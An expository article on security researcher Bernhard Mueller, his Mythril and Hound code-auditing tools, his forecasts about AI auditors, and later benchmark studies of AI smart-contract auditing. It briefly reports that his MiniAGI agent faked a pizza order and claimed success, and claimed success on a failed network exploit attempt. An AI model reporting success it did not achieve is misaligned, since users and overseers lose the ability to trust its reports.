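# Bernhard Mueller on AI-driven hacking and security auditing

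## Who Bernhard Mueller is and what he has said about AI and hacking

Bernhard Mueller is a security researcher who builds tools that find exploitable flaws in software. He created Mythril, a program that searches Ethereum smart contracts for bugs, and in 2025 he published Hound, an AI agent that audits code. In October 2025 he became research lead for the AI product of Sherlock, a company that sells security reviews to blockchain projects. His known forecasts about AI come from two short interviews on Sherlock's website. They cover when AI will match skilled auditors at finding vulnerabilities and what work will then remain for people.

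### Smart contracts, audits and how to score a bug finder

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept in sync by many computers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), smart contracts secure more than $100 billion in assets. Outsiders can usually inspect the code, but developers often cannot change it after deployment, so a flawed contract may keep paying out after a theft. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, describes this transparency and immutability as both strengths and limitations.

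Developers therefore pay for an audit, a review of the code for security flaws, usually before release. Sherlock puts 2026 prices at $8,000 to more than $300,000. Some developers also hold an audit contest, in which many reviewers compete publicly to find flaws in the same code and earn money for valid findings. A contest produces a list of confirmed bugs, so an AI system can be tested by running it on the same code and counting how many of those bugs it finds.

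Suppose a contest turned up 20 bugs. A tool files 50 reports on the same code, and 8 of them each match a different bug on the list. Its recall, the share of the known bugs that it found, is 8/20, or 40%. Its precision, the share of its reports that match real bugs, is 8/50, or 16%. Researchers often combine the two into a score called F1, the harmonic mean: 2 × 0.40 × 0.16 / (0.40 + 0.16), or about 23%. An ordinary average would give 28%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a tool can't get a good F1 by flagging every line. Somebody also has to read the other 42 reports. This is part of triage, which means sorting reported flaws into real and false and ranking the real ones by importance.

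### From Mythril to language models

Mueller writes in his profile on the audit platform Cantina, *muellerberndt*, that he has been a white-hat hacker, someone who breaks into systems to report their flaws, since 1997. According to The Org's *Bernhard Mueller*, he helped create a mobile app security standard published by OWASP, a nonprofit that writes security guidance. InfoconDB's *Bernhard Mueller* lists two nominations and one win for his mobile and blockchain security research at the Pwnie Awards, the security field's half-joking annual prizes. He wrote Mythril in early 2017 and soon afterwards joined ConsenSys Diligence, an Ethereum auditing firm, as an auditor and engineer.

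Mythril works by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for any input, rather than on particular inputs as an ordinary test does. At each branch, Mythril records the condition for going each way, so each path through the code becomes a logical formula that an input must satisfy to follow it. A solver (Mythril uses Z3, from Microsoft Research) then searches for values that make the formula true. If the path leads to a bug, any values it finds are an input that triggers the bug. If the formula contradicts itself, no input can follow that path.

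Mueller (2018), in *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and Real Profit*, explained this with a toy contract containing two functions. The first takes a number and asserts that four times the number is less than 1,024. The solver returns 256 as a counterexample, because four times 256 is exactly 1,024. The second function rejects any number above 256, then asserts that four times the number is at most 1,024. This assertion could fail only if a number no greater than 256 exceeded 1,024 when multiplied by four. No such number exists, so the tool proves the assertion safe without trying any of the roughly 10⁷⁷ values that a 256-bit input can take.

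Symbolic execution tends to become impractical for large programs because the number of paths grows very fast. Mueller argued that the Ethereum virtual machine, the simple computer on which these contracts run, is small enough for the tool to cover every path through a typical contract. The paper earned one of his Pwnie nominations, listed in Pwnie Awards' *The 2018 Pwnie Nominee For Most Innovative Research* (2018). Even on a simple machine, somebody has to write down what must never happen before a solver can check for it. The programmer of the toy contract had done this with an assertion, but often nobody has done it for a lending service with its own rules about collateral, interest and who may withdraw what.

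Mueller left ConsenSys Diligence in 2020 for what he describes as a four-year break. During that time, under the name muellerberndt, he released *MiniAGI*, a small agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools and memory, to carry out tasks with many steps. The code last changed on 14 June 2023, according to the listing in What's Trending in AI's *mini-agi*. Mueller published transcripts of the agent drawing a car, writing a Snake game and trying to order a salami pizza. In the pizza run, the agent found that the web address it had relied on did not exist, wrote a function that simulated placing an order, and reported that it had accomplished the objective. False reports like this are also a problem for anyone who wants an agent to report security bugs.

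By 2025 he was working again as an independent researcher. In May he came second of 25 in a Cantina contest and won about $20,000. In September he described his auditing agent in *Hound* (Mueller, 2025), and in October he joined Sherlock.

### October 2025: a precursor to human audits

Sherlock (2025) announced his arrival on 9 October with a five-question interview. Mueller said he had experimented with AI auditing "since the early GPT-3 days" and that only the latest models had begun to uncover interesting, complex bugs. In everyday use, he thought AI was best at raising the baseline by catching simpler vulnerabilities. He had seen benchmarks in which models caught about a quarter of the bugs in audit contests, and he concluded that AI made "a great precursor to human audits". A team would run the tool first, fix what it found, and then bring in human auditors.

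He did not name the benchmarks. The quarter is a recall figure, and he gave no precision figure, so a reader can't tell how many false reports came with each real bug. The quarter is at least plausible for the time, since Hound had found 31% of the known bugs in the five-project test he published a month earlier.

Mueller then predicted that, with "the right reasoning pipelines and engineering tricks", AI would reach the level of a senior human auditor "in the next few years". He expected much of the progress to come from better models, but he also expected that someone would have to build the right software around them, which was the job he had just taken.

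### November 2025: approaching human level

Sherlock announced version 2 of its AI auditor on 9 November. Four days later it published a second interview, *Inside the Lab* (2025), in which Mueller explained the upgrade. He said version 2 reasoned in more steps, built a better model of the code it was auditing, and checked possible bugs more closely before confirming or rejecting them. He also said it found more high-impact bugs and raised fewer false alarms than version 1. He was therefore claiming better recall, at least for serious bugs, and probably better precision (both defined above), but he gave no figures for either.

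In a leading question, the interviewer asserted that the model already reasoned about vulnerabilities better than most auditors could a year before, and asked what would always require a human and how long it would be "until we're wrong about that too". Mueller replied that even with version 2 "approaching human-level performance", people still triaged findings and balanced technical severity against business impact. He said the gap was closing quickly but, in his best-known phrase, "we expect humans to stay in the pilot seat for the foreseeable future." He ended the interview by saying the product was meant to scale human auditors' expertise, not replace them.

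This kind of triage involves judging how serious a bug is as well as whether it is real. For example, a flaw could let an attacker freeze withdrawals for an hour. How serious that is depends on who uses the service, what else relies on it and what the team has promised its customers, and much of that information isn't in the code.

### Why he expects fast progress, and what he thinks is hard

Mueller argues for speed because the underlying models change quickly. In October he said that their capabilities leap forward every few months. In November he said that major advances arrive several times a year, and that AI audits looked nothing like those of two years before. Both times he concluded that a team has to rethink its method from first principles after each advance, because a pipeline designed around the weaknesses of last year's models doesn't make full use of this year's.

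This supports a short forecast, but it is a little at odds with his emphasis on engineering. If every new model makes the old design obsolete, some of the structure around the model may be temporary too, and a new model with little around it might match an older, more elaborate agent. Mueller would presumably answer that there is always a better design for the current model. He spoke of a "massive design space" beyond simply showing a model the code. Only tests can determine how much of an AI auditor's performance comes from the model and how much from its scaffold, the software that plans its steps and chooses what it reads.

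Mueller said in October that the most critical bugs often depend on how one specific system works, and he named reasoning about business logic as the real challenge for the coming year. To give a made-up example, a contract pays a weekly reward in proportion to each user's balance at the moment of the claim. Someone borrows a large sum, deposits it, claims the reward and repays the loan within a single transaction. The code runs exactly as written, and it is flawed only because the designers wanted to reward people who leave their money in. A tool that checks for standard coding errors will miss this flaw, and so will a symbolic executor unless someone has first stated the rule that the trick breaks.

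Mueller's proposed solution, as he described it in both interviews, is to simulate what the best auditors do. The Hound paper contains his fullest account of this approach. According to Mueller, expert auditors scan a codebase broadly to see which parts interact and where the money flows, rather than reading it from end to end. They keep a mental map that they revise over days or weeks, and form explicit suspicions that they are willing to drop. Once they know the system, they closely examine the places where its behavior seems to differ from what was intended. He added that the top performers in contests rely mainly on a code editor and careful reading, and that heavy analysis tools help only occasionally.

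That is a striking thing for the creator of Mythril to write. He offers it as an intuition, without data, though his experience as an auditor and contestant makes his intuition better informed than most. Human auditors skim and sketch partly because they tire and cannot hold fifty files in their heads. A model has different constraints, so it's less obvious that it should work the same way. Mueller has not given up on the older methods, either. In November he said that Sherlock was exploring closer integration with symbolic execution and with fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs to see what breaks.

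### Five weeks apart

In October, Mueller said that AI caught the simpler bugs and was a few years from senior level. Five weeks later, he said that one AI product was approaching human level. That is a large change in a short time, and Sherlock said version 2 took months of work, so much of it must have existed when Mueller gave the first interview.

The statements can be reconciled. The October figure was about models on benchmarks in general, while the November remark was about a single system. "Human-level" is also a looser standard than "senior". Finding a quarter of the bugs in a contest can be a good result, because the full list combines the findings of everyone who entered. If a hundred reviewers find 40 bugs between them, most will have found only a few each. A tool that finds ten could outscore the typical entrant and still miss all the bugs that set the winner apart. On that reading,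 Mueller could have believed both statements at once. But he never said which human he had in mind, so the reading depends on a definition he didn't give.

The job he assigned to people did change between the interviews. In October, the human audit came after the machine's to find what the machine could not. In November, he described people mainly as judges of what the machine had found. The second arrangement requires much more trust in the tool's recall, since a person who triages reports will never see a bug that the tool failed to report. Figures would have helped here, but the second interview includes no benchmark, no recall or precision, and no comparison with an auditor working on the same code. Improvement over version 1 is little evidence of how close the tool is to a human auditor.

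Both interviews appeared on the website of Sherlock, which employs Mueller and sells the product. That is a reason to discount both the praise of version 2 and the reassurance about people, because Sherlock sells human audits and contests alongside its AI assistant and would gain little by announcing that customers could skip them. The October interview deserves more weight because Mueller volunteered a limitation that did not help his new employer, gave a rough number, and made a forecast that could turn out wrong, although "senior" and "few" leave plenty of room for argument. "The foreseeable future" commits him to less, since he expects to rebuild his methods several times a year and so cannot foresee very far.

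### On attackers

Mueller's early work on smart contracts was as much about attack as defence. In the abstract of his 2018 conference talk, *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and ACTUAL Profit*, he promised to show how to generate exploits automatically with a solver. *Practical Smart Contract Security Analysis and Exploitation* (Mueller, November 2018) included the automatic looting of vulnerable contracts among its topics. His 2019 slides for the hacker conference DEF CON, *The Ether Wars*, dealt with exploits, counter-exploits and honeypots, which are contracts baited to trap would-be thieves. Attack and defence are hard to separate with a symbolic tool, because the input that proves a bug exists can also exploit it. All of this work concerned solvers and came before language models were useful for it.

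One of Mueller's MiniAGI transcripts from 2023 shows the agent testing the security of a machine on a local network. It scanned the target, tried several publicly known exploits, failed at least once and then reported success. Mueller was therefore already trying GPT-era agents on offensive tasks, but the run is weak evidence of what they could do, because the same agent had also reported success with the pizza. He warned users that the agent might suggest harmful commands by accident. In September 2025, he announced a tutorial on Hound in a Reddit post, reproduced in OffSeq's *Using AI Agents for Code Auditing*, and asked readers to use the tool "for ethical auditing only". No statements by him from 2026 were found, nor any arguing that AI will help attackers more than defenders or the reverse.

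## Hound, his experiment in automated code auditing

Hound maps a codebase and then uses the maps to look for security flaws. Mueller released the code along with the paper, whereas Sherlock's product is proprietary, so Hound is the best place to see what he means by simulating an expert auditor and to examine whether this approach works.

### Why models struggle with large codebases

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A flaw in a large project may depend on two functions in different files, and a model that sees only one of them cannot find it. Developers usually respond with retrieval, in which software selects the pieces of code to show the model. A common method converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. Mueller objects that this tends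 to fetch similar-looking code. A question about withdrawals might return six functions with "withdraw" in their names but miss the permission check they all depend on, because the check doesn't contain that word.

He describes two further problems. When a model has little evidence, it may invent some and report a bug that isn't in the code. An audit also takes many steps, so an agent eventually can no longer hold its full history and loses the record of what it has checked or why it dismissed a possible bug.

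### Cards, graphs and three models

Hound starts by cutting the code into what Mueller calls cards. Each card is a slice of one file, stored with the file's name and the slice's start and end positions. The cards don't overlap, and they contain the exact original text rather than a summary, so any later claim about the code can be traced to the lines it is based on.

A language model then reads a sample of the cards and proposes several graphs. Each graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by labelled links, or edges. A node might stand for a function, a user role or a stored balance. An edge might record that one function calls another, or that a particular check guards a function. The first graph always covers the overall architecture, and the model chooses the rest to suit the project, such as one showing where money moves and another showing who may do what. The model adds nodes, edges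 and notes over repeated passes until it finds nothing new to add. The notes are either observations about what the code does or assumptions about what must be true for it to be safe.

Nodes and edges also carry references to cards. When a model requests a node, Hound loads only the cards attached to that node and its edges. This replaces the search for similar text and can bring together code from distant files. But retrieval is only as good as the graph. If the model that built the graph missed a link, the models that rely on it may never receive the code at the other end.

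Hound divides the audit among three models. The Scout acts as the junior auditor, moving through the graphs, loading code and writing notes. The Strategist acts as the senior auditor, planning investigations and proposing possible bugs. It works from the graphs and their notes without seeing the code, because Mueller thinks contradictions are easier to spot with less detail. The Finalizer checks the stronger claims against the source files. A user can assign an expensive model to the Strategist and a cheaper one to the Scout, which performs most of the steps.

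Hound records each suspected bug as a hypothesis with a title, a severity, links to the relevant nodes and a confidence q between 0 and 1. New evidence moves q up or down, and Hound rejects a hypothesis once q falls to 0.1 or below. The Finalizer sets q to 1 if it confirms a hypothesis and to 0 if it rejects it. Undecided cases stay open for a person to review, with q around 0.5. A model picks these numbers, and the paper gives no rule for how far evidence should move them, so q is closer to the model's opinion than to a measured probability.

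Hound keeps its graphs and hypotheses on disk between sessions, which deals with much of the memory problem. Within a session, it condenses older history into short notes once the context window is about three-quarters full and keeps roughly the last five actions word for word.

### From broad sweep to deep investigation

Mueller wanted Hound to survey a project before chasing hunches, as he says good auditors do. It tracks progress with a coverage score:

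p = w_V × (visited nodes / all nodes) + w_C × (visited cards / all cards)

The weights w_V and w_C add up to 1. Suppose they are equal, and Hound has visited 80 of 100 nodes and 150 of 200 cards. Then p = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.775. The default threshold is about 0.9, so the sweep continues. At 95 nodes and 180 cards, p reaches 0.925 and Hound switches to deep investigations.

Hound is less mechanical than the paper's formal notation can make it look. The formula determines only which instructions the Strategist receives, and a language model then chooses what to investigate. During the sweep, its instructions are to prefer unvisited components. Afterwards, they are to prefer contradictions between assumptions and observations, places where a lot of money is at risk, and ideas it has not tried. The Strategist labels each investigation with a priority from 1 to 10 and an expected impact,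 but the software never combines these into a score.

Coverage also measures what the models have opened, so a card that the Scout loaded but misread still counts in full.

### A missing check, from graph to verdict

For example, an invented vault holds tokens for its depositors, including Alice, who has 100. Two functions, `withdraw` and `withdrawTo`, check that the caller owns the deposit and then call `payOut`, which sends the tokens. A developer later adds `migrate`, in a separate file, so that users can move their deposits to a new version of the vault. `migrate` takes an owner and a destination as inputs and also calls `payOut`, but the developer forgot to include the ownership check.

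In Hound's money-flow graph, `withdraw`, `withdrawTo` and `migrate` each have an edge to `payOut`. In the permissions graph, `withdraw` and `withdrawTo` have edges to the ownership check, but `migrate` does not. An earlier pass recorded an assumption on the `payOut` node that callers have already checked ownership. The Strategist compares the graphs, finds that they show no ownership check for `migrate`, and has the Scout investigate until it either finds the check or establishes that it is missing.

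The Scout loads the exact text of `migrate` and `payOut`, even though they are in different files. The Strategist then proposes the hypothesis that anyone can take another user's deposit through `migrate`, with high severity and q = 0.6. The Scout looks for a check in a less obvious place, such as a parent contract the vault inherits from. It finds none, and q rises to 0.85. The Finalizer reads the files, confirms the hypothesis, and sets q to 1.

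If the parent contract does limit `migrate` to administrators, the Finalizer should reject the claim. But it loads only a few files, and if the parent contract is not among them, the customer receives a false report without anyone having run the code.

### Why the maker of Mythril left the solver out

Hound does not use symbolic execution, the method behind Mythril, mostly for practical reasons. Conventional analysis tools need a parser for each programming language and often a project that compiles, so they can fail on an unusual layout or a mix of languages. Hound works on raw text and can attempt to audit anything its underlying model can read. Mueller accepts that conventional tools may supply extra evidence, as long as the audit can proceed without them.

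Other research supports his low expectations. Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, cite an analysis of 127 real attacks that cost $2.3 billion in total. Existing tools could detect the flaw in a quarter of the cases, which accounted for only 12% of the losses. *Enhancing Reliability of Symbolic Execution Tools for Smart Contract Analysis* (2026) reports that the unmodified version of Mythril also raised 102 false alarms on benchmark contracts labelled as free of vulnerabilities.

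But Hound also raises many false alarms, so other tools' false alarms are a poor reason to prefer it. Mythril can prove an assertion safe with its solver. Hound has no solver, so its Finalizer's verdicts are not proofs. Heimdallr, the competing agent that Hu and colleagues built, still uses some of the older methods. It maps code with a conventional analyser and checks arithmetic with Z3, the solver Mythril uses.

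### The ScaBench test

Mueller tested Hound on ScaBench, a collection of code from audit contests for comparing AI auditors. Its August 2025 edition contains 31 projects with 555 known vulnerabilities, 114 of them high or critical, from contests on Code4rena, Cantina and Sherlock over the previous year. The maintainers keep adding projects because the published findings of older contests may be in a model's training data. Mueller used five of the 31 projects, with 109 known vulnerabilities in total, and did not explain why he chose them. The paper links to a copy of Hound's code under the benchmark's GitHub organisation, so the evaluation was not independent.

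He compared Hound with a baseline analyser. In the one ScaBench publishes, GPT-5 reads each file on its own and lists the flaws it sees. It would never read the vault's `migrate` and `payOut` together.

The scoring program, *auditagent-scoring-algo*, comes from Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company with its own AI auditor. For each known bug, the program gives a language model the tool's reports in batches of ten. It runs the model three times to check whether any report describes that bug, and uses the majority result. A report can match only one known bug. The program counts partial matches separately and treats the remaining reports as false positives unless they are merely informational.

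| Project | Known bugs | Baseline: found / reports | Hound: found / reports | Baseline F1 | Hound F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal-delegation | 17 | 0 / 10 | 2 / 42 | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| tn-contracts | 23 | 3 / 15 | 9 / 66 | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| kinetiq | 25 | 3 / 22 | 5 / 128 | 12.8% | 6.5% |
| lambowin | 14 | 2 / 14 | 5 / 54 | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| secondswap | 30 | 1 / 15 | 13 / 79 | 4.4% | 23.9% |
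| All five | 109 | 9 / 76 | 34 / 369 | 9.7% | 14.2% |

Hound's recall was 31.2%, against 8.3% for the baseline. Its precision was a little lower (9.2% against 11.8%) and its F1 was higher (14.2% against 9.7%). When Mueller announced the tool on the forum Hacker News, he wrote of "31.2% true positives", which readers could mistake for the share of reports that were right, though fewer than one in ten matched a known bug.

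That left 335 reports without a match. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to dismiss each one, which is a generous assumption for subtle claims, they take about 84 hours, or two working weeks. On kinetiq the reviewer would read 128 reports to find five known bugs. Across all five projects the rate is about 11 reports, or less than three hours of reading, for each known bug. That time is worth spending on a bug that could empty a vault but not on a trivial one, and Mueller did not break the results down by severity. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten reports in a row may also fail to read the eleventh properly.

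### How much of the gain comes from the design

Hound found more known bugs than the baseline in every project, but secondswap accounted for 12 of the 25 additional finds. Without that project, Hound's recall is 26.6% (21 of 79 bugs) against the baseline's 10.1% (8 of 79), and its lead in F1 disappears, with both systems at 11.4%.

Mueller credits the graphs and the hypothesis system for the improvement. He may be right, but he never ran Hound without either of them, and the comparison changed several other things. Only Hound could read across files, and it filed almost five times as many reports as the baseline. A fairer control would have pooled the results of five baseline runs to see how many more bugs repeated runs alone would find. Those runs might well have produced the same reports again and still found far fewer bugs than Hound. Hound's 293 additional reports identified 25 more bugs,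 a rate of 8.5%, which is respectable given that the easiest bugs tend to be found first.

Mueller also did not say which models Hound used in the test. If they were stronger than the baseline's, they account for some of the gain. By contrast, Xue, She and colleagues (2026), in *Shuttle*, kept the model fixed while they revised a different auditing system, and recall rose from 28.6% to 70.3% on projects they had not used for the revisions.

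The precision figures may understate both tools' accuracy, because the scorer counts a report as false if it matches nothing on the contest's list, and the contestants may have missed real bugs. Nethermind ran its AI tool after 29 finished manual audits and reported finding valid issues that the auditors had missed in 62% of the projects. The company had an interest in that result, and a public contest puts more people on the code than an ordinary audit does. Still, if 30 of Hound's 335 unmatched reports described real bugs, its precision would rise from 9.2% to 17.3%. Only a manual check of both tools' unmatched reports could settle this, and Mueller did not report one.

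It is also unclear whether all 369 reports had passed the Finalizer. If they had, Hound gave full confidence to all of them even though more than nine in ten matched nothing, and the Finalizer was letting through far too many.

Hu and colleagues later tested Hound and got much worse results. It detected 20.0% of the 50 past exploits in two test sets. On 30 Sherlock contests it found 0.64% of the known bugs, with a precision of 19.8%, and took about 7.6 hours and cost about $9.60 per 10,000 lines of code. The fall in recall from 31.2% to 0.64% is too large to blame on harder projects. Higher precision with almost no recall suggests that Hound filed very few reports, perhaps because the runs stopped early or kept only confirmed findings. Its deep investigations have no natural end, so its results depend heavily on how long a user lets it run. Hu and colleagues did not state the model or the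 settings. They were also comparing Hound with their own product, and at one point they call it a static analysis tool, although Mueller had tried not to depend on static analysis. Their figures are weak evidence of what Hound can do at its best, but someone who downloads it may not get the published results.

### Mueller's own repairs

Mueller acknowledges Hound's low precision, writing that the system "still emits many plausible, ultimately incorrect hypotheses". His main proposed remedy is to check them sooner. For example, Hound might report a hypothesis only if two independent pieces of code or two different graphs support it. Sherlock says that version 3 of its AI auditor re-checks every candidate in a separate stage before the customer sees it. This is similar to Mueller's proposal, but it is unclear how much of that stage is his work.

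He also wants the agent to write and run small proof-of-concept tests during the audit. For the vault, the test would have Bob, who has deposited nothing, call `migrate` with Alice as the owner and himself as the destination. If Bob ends up with Alice's 100 tokens, the bug is real. If the call fails, Hound can lower q immediately, before the false hypothesis affects the next round of planning.

This looks like the most valuable item on his list, but a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one because the model may have written a bad attack. Mueller's plan to let failed tests refute hypotheses quickly could therefore discard real bugs. A successful test can also mislead if the agent runs it against a stand-in for the contract that it wrote itself, much as MiniAGI did with its pizza order, so the test has to run against the project's actual code.

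He also proposes smaller changes, such as having Hound merge reports that describe the same flaw in different words, drop weak leads with little impact, and keep a record across sessions of the suspicions it has already disproved. Another is to match the titles and categories of its findings to the scorer's expected labels, which might turn five partial matches into full ones and raise recall to 39 of 109, or 35.8%, without Hound finding anything new.

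Mueller aimed to cut the number of reports per known bug from 10.9 to 8 or fewer while keeping recall at 30% or more. The baseline, which had none of this machinery, produced 8.4.

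## How close AI auditors have come to human auditors

In 2023, two firms that sell smart contract audits tested OpenAI's models for auditing and found them too unreliable. Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits* covers four months of work on a tool built around Codex, OpenAI's model for code. On eight larger programs, the tool reported 15 ways in which ownership of a contract could change, 4 of them false. In another test, half of its 12 reports of integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its variable, were false. The firm ran some of the same experiments on GPT-4, which had just come out, and called it an incremental improvement. At OpenZeppelin, Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues gave GPT-4 28 puzzles, each a contract with a flaw to exploit. It solved 19 of the 23 puzzles released before its training data ended but failed 4 of the 5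 newer ones, so its training data probably included solutions to many of the older puzzles.

Mueller made his forecasts two and a half years later, when models were much better. Tests from 2026 bear on his claims that AI catches mainly simpler bugs, that it will reach a senior auditor's level within a few years, and that imitating human auditors is the way to find deeper bugs.

### Eight old audits, repeated by AI

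The closest comparison with human auditors comes from Dedaub, another company that sells audits. In November 2026, Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* described an experiment in which Dedaub set aside its reports on eight finished audits and had AI agents audit the same code. Six of the projects were in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, and the other two ran on the Sui and TON blockchains. Teams of two to four people had spent 4 to 30 working days on each project and reported 61 serious bugs in total.

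The agents received no hints. Some were a leading model given a short request to audit the code. The most elaborate were pipelines that mapped a project, searched it in parallel and tried to prove each bug before reporting it. An AI program matched the agents' findings to the human reports, and Dedaub's staff reviewed the serious findings by hand.

Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. On the six Solidity projects, which had 22 serious bugs, the median agent's recall rose from 23% to 45%. Together, the agents found 73% of those bugs, up from 59%. The results for all eight projects follow.

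| Severity | Bugs in the human reports | Of these, found by at least one agent | Extra bugs that only agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| All | 61 | 32 | 16 |

Counting the 16 extra bugs, the auditors found 61 of 77 (79%) and the agents found 48 (62%). This comparison favors the AI because it combines the findings from every setup Dedaub tried, while each project had one human team. The auditors had also worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't measure what the two would find together.

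### Simple bugs are not always minor ones

The agents found 17 of the 22 critical and high bugs but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. This can fit Mueller's claim that AI catches the simpler bugs, because severity measures damage, and a very damaging bug can be easy to find. If anyone can call a function that empties a vault, a careful reader will notice. A fee that differs slightly from the one in the project's documentation does less harm, but only someone who knows what the fee should be can spot the error. Mansouri reports that the medium bugs AI still missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's specification, which is roughly what Mueller had said would be hard.

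Mueller also said that the most critical bugs often depend on how one particular system works. The agents found six of the eight critical bugs, so either those six were not system-specific or the models have become better at finding bugs that are.

The Sui audit, which covered code written in the Move language, had 28 of the 61 serious bugs. The agents found only 9 of those 28, so this audit accounts for 19 of the 29 bugs that no agent found. Some of the agents' apparent trouble with subtle bugs may therefore just be trouble with Move. That trouble seems to be shrinking, since the agents had found only 3 of the 28 in June.

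Well-known types of flaw were also the easiest for AI agents to find in a test on recent thefts. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) re-ran EVMbench, which OpenAI had helped create to test whether agents could find serious contract bugs from past audits. Zhou works at BlockSec, a blockchain security company. The best of their 26 combinations of model and scaffold found 47.5% of the 120 bugs. OpenZeppelin (2026) had warned that EVMbench scores might reflect memorised audit reports, so Peng and colleagues added 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws behind these attacks. All or nearly all the agents caught the same six flaws, which involved familiar mistakes such as missing permission checks.

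### The unwritten rule

A business logic flaw is one kind of logic bug, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often one that nobody has written down. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, has noted that almost all the contract vulnerabilities in one of its earlier studies were logic bugs. In December 2026 it published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which compares four ways to find such bugs with a language model.

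Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that researchers collected 21 old bugs from a database, an image reader and two compression tools. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix and asked for inputs that would trigger the bug. An input counted if the fixed and unfixed versions responded to it differently. In blind trials the model had only the code, while in informed trials the researchers also told it the rule that the code broke.

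| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

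Code review found nearly twice as many bugs when the model knew the rule the code was meant to follow. With the rule in hand, the model could usually find the violation, so the hard part was working out what the code was supposed to do. Mueller had the same problem with Mythril, and Hound notes assumptions on its graphs to try to help a model overcome it. Newer models are better at inferring the rule themselves. In blind code review, Claude Opus 4.5, released in the month of Mueller's second interview, found 5 of the 21 bugs, and Mythos 5.2 found 15 a year later.

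The study has two weaknesses as evidence about audits. None of the 21 bugs was in a smart contract. The model could also submit up to 1,000 inputs per run without a penalty for wrong ones, whereas a client would not rehire an auditor who filed that many guesses.

### Does the scaffold matter?

In Anthropic's test, the simplest methods worked best. That fits Mueller's view of how top contestants work, but gives less support to Sherlock's interest in fuzzing and symbolic execution.

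A test by Cecuro, a company that sells an AI auditor, seems to point the other way. Cecuro ran two agents on 90 contracts for decentralized finance (DeFi), which covers lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. Attackers had exploited all 90 between October 2024 and early 2026. Both agents used GPT-5.1, according to Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities*. A general coding agent detected the vulnerability in 34% of the contracts, and Cecuro's specialised agent detected it in 92%.

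Cecuro's researchers blamed the general agent's failures partly on poor coverage. In some runs, the agent used most of its budget on a peripheral contract and never reached the vulnerable function. It also tended to stop after a few findings, even when it had a to-do list and reminders. Mueller built Hound's coverage score to prevent such gaps.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare agentic code review with different methods. In Anthropic's blind trials, it beat fuzzing, symbolic execution and informal proofs, but was not compared with a pipeline designed around a particular kind of software. Cecuro used such a pipeline, and it beat an agent that Cecuro describes as "baseline agentic code review". Anthropic also used a newer and stronger model, which may need less supervision to keep searching.

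Anthropic's study is good evidence that traditional analysis tools do little to help a strong model find logic bugs. Cecuro's study is some evidence that a weaker model performs well below its ability without direction, but it can't show that the direction should imitate a human auditor. The specialised agent may have done better because of its knowledge of DeFi attacks or because it searched for longer.

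There are also reasons to doubt the 92%. Cecuro released the contracts and the general agent but not its own agent, so outsiders can't repeat the important half of the test. Every contract was vulnerable, so readers can learn little from the score about false alarms on safe code. The company's press release, *Specialized AI Detects 92% of Real-World DeFi Exploits Worth $97M* (2026), puts the losses from all 90 attacks at $228 million. If the $97 million in the title was calculated the same way, the seven or so contracts that the agent missed account for more than half of the losses.

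Other tests suggest a smaller advantage for scaffolds. Peng and colleagues ran three models in different general-purpose scaffolds and found that an open-source one did better by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points in five of six comparisons. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports 67% recall for the company's own specialised product and 47% for a Claude Opus model. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) covers 83 sets of instructions that people have written for auditing agents. The best combination of model and agent improved its detection score by 22.8% with these instructions, but the benefit depended more on the model than on the agent.

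Dedaub's experiment is the most useful here because it covers two generations of models. In June, the best purpose-built agent pipeline found 40% of the serious Solidity bugs and a plain model found 23%. Four months later, the figures were 60% and 45%, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each beat all of June's pipelines with a single prompt. The best pipeline's 15-point lead is provisional because Dedaub had re-run its heaviest and highest-scoring pipeline on only four of the six projects. That pipeline also cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt, though the difference hardly matters for a contract that will hold millions of dollars.

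Mueller responded to this dispute in 2025, before any of these tests, by saying that a team has to rebuild its methods whenever the models improve. Dedaub's figures fit this view well, since the old pipelines lost to new models, while a pipeline with new models beat those models on their own. But his response could be used to excuse almost any defeat, because any scaffold that loses to a plain model can be called out of date. A fairer test is whether the best current scaffold keeps its lead over several generations of models. It has kept its lead for one generation so far, though the margin shrank slightly.

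His more specific idea, that the scaffold should copy the way auditors work, has not been tested. Dedaub's pipelines map a project before looking for bugs, as Hound does, but they also search in parallel, which one auditor cannot do. A proper test would run the same model with the same budget in a human-like scaffold and in one with a different design.

### How far from a senior auditor?

Median recall doubled in four months, but the gain was only about five bugs out of 22, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. At that rate, "the next few years" looks like a cautious forecast, though the remaining bugs are likely to be harder to find than the ones the agents already catch.

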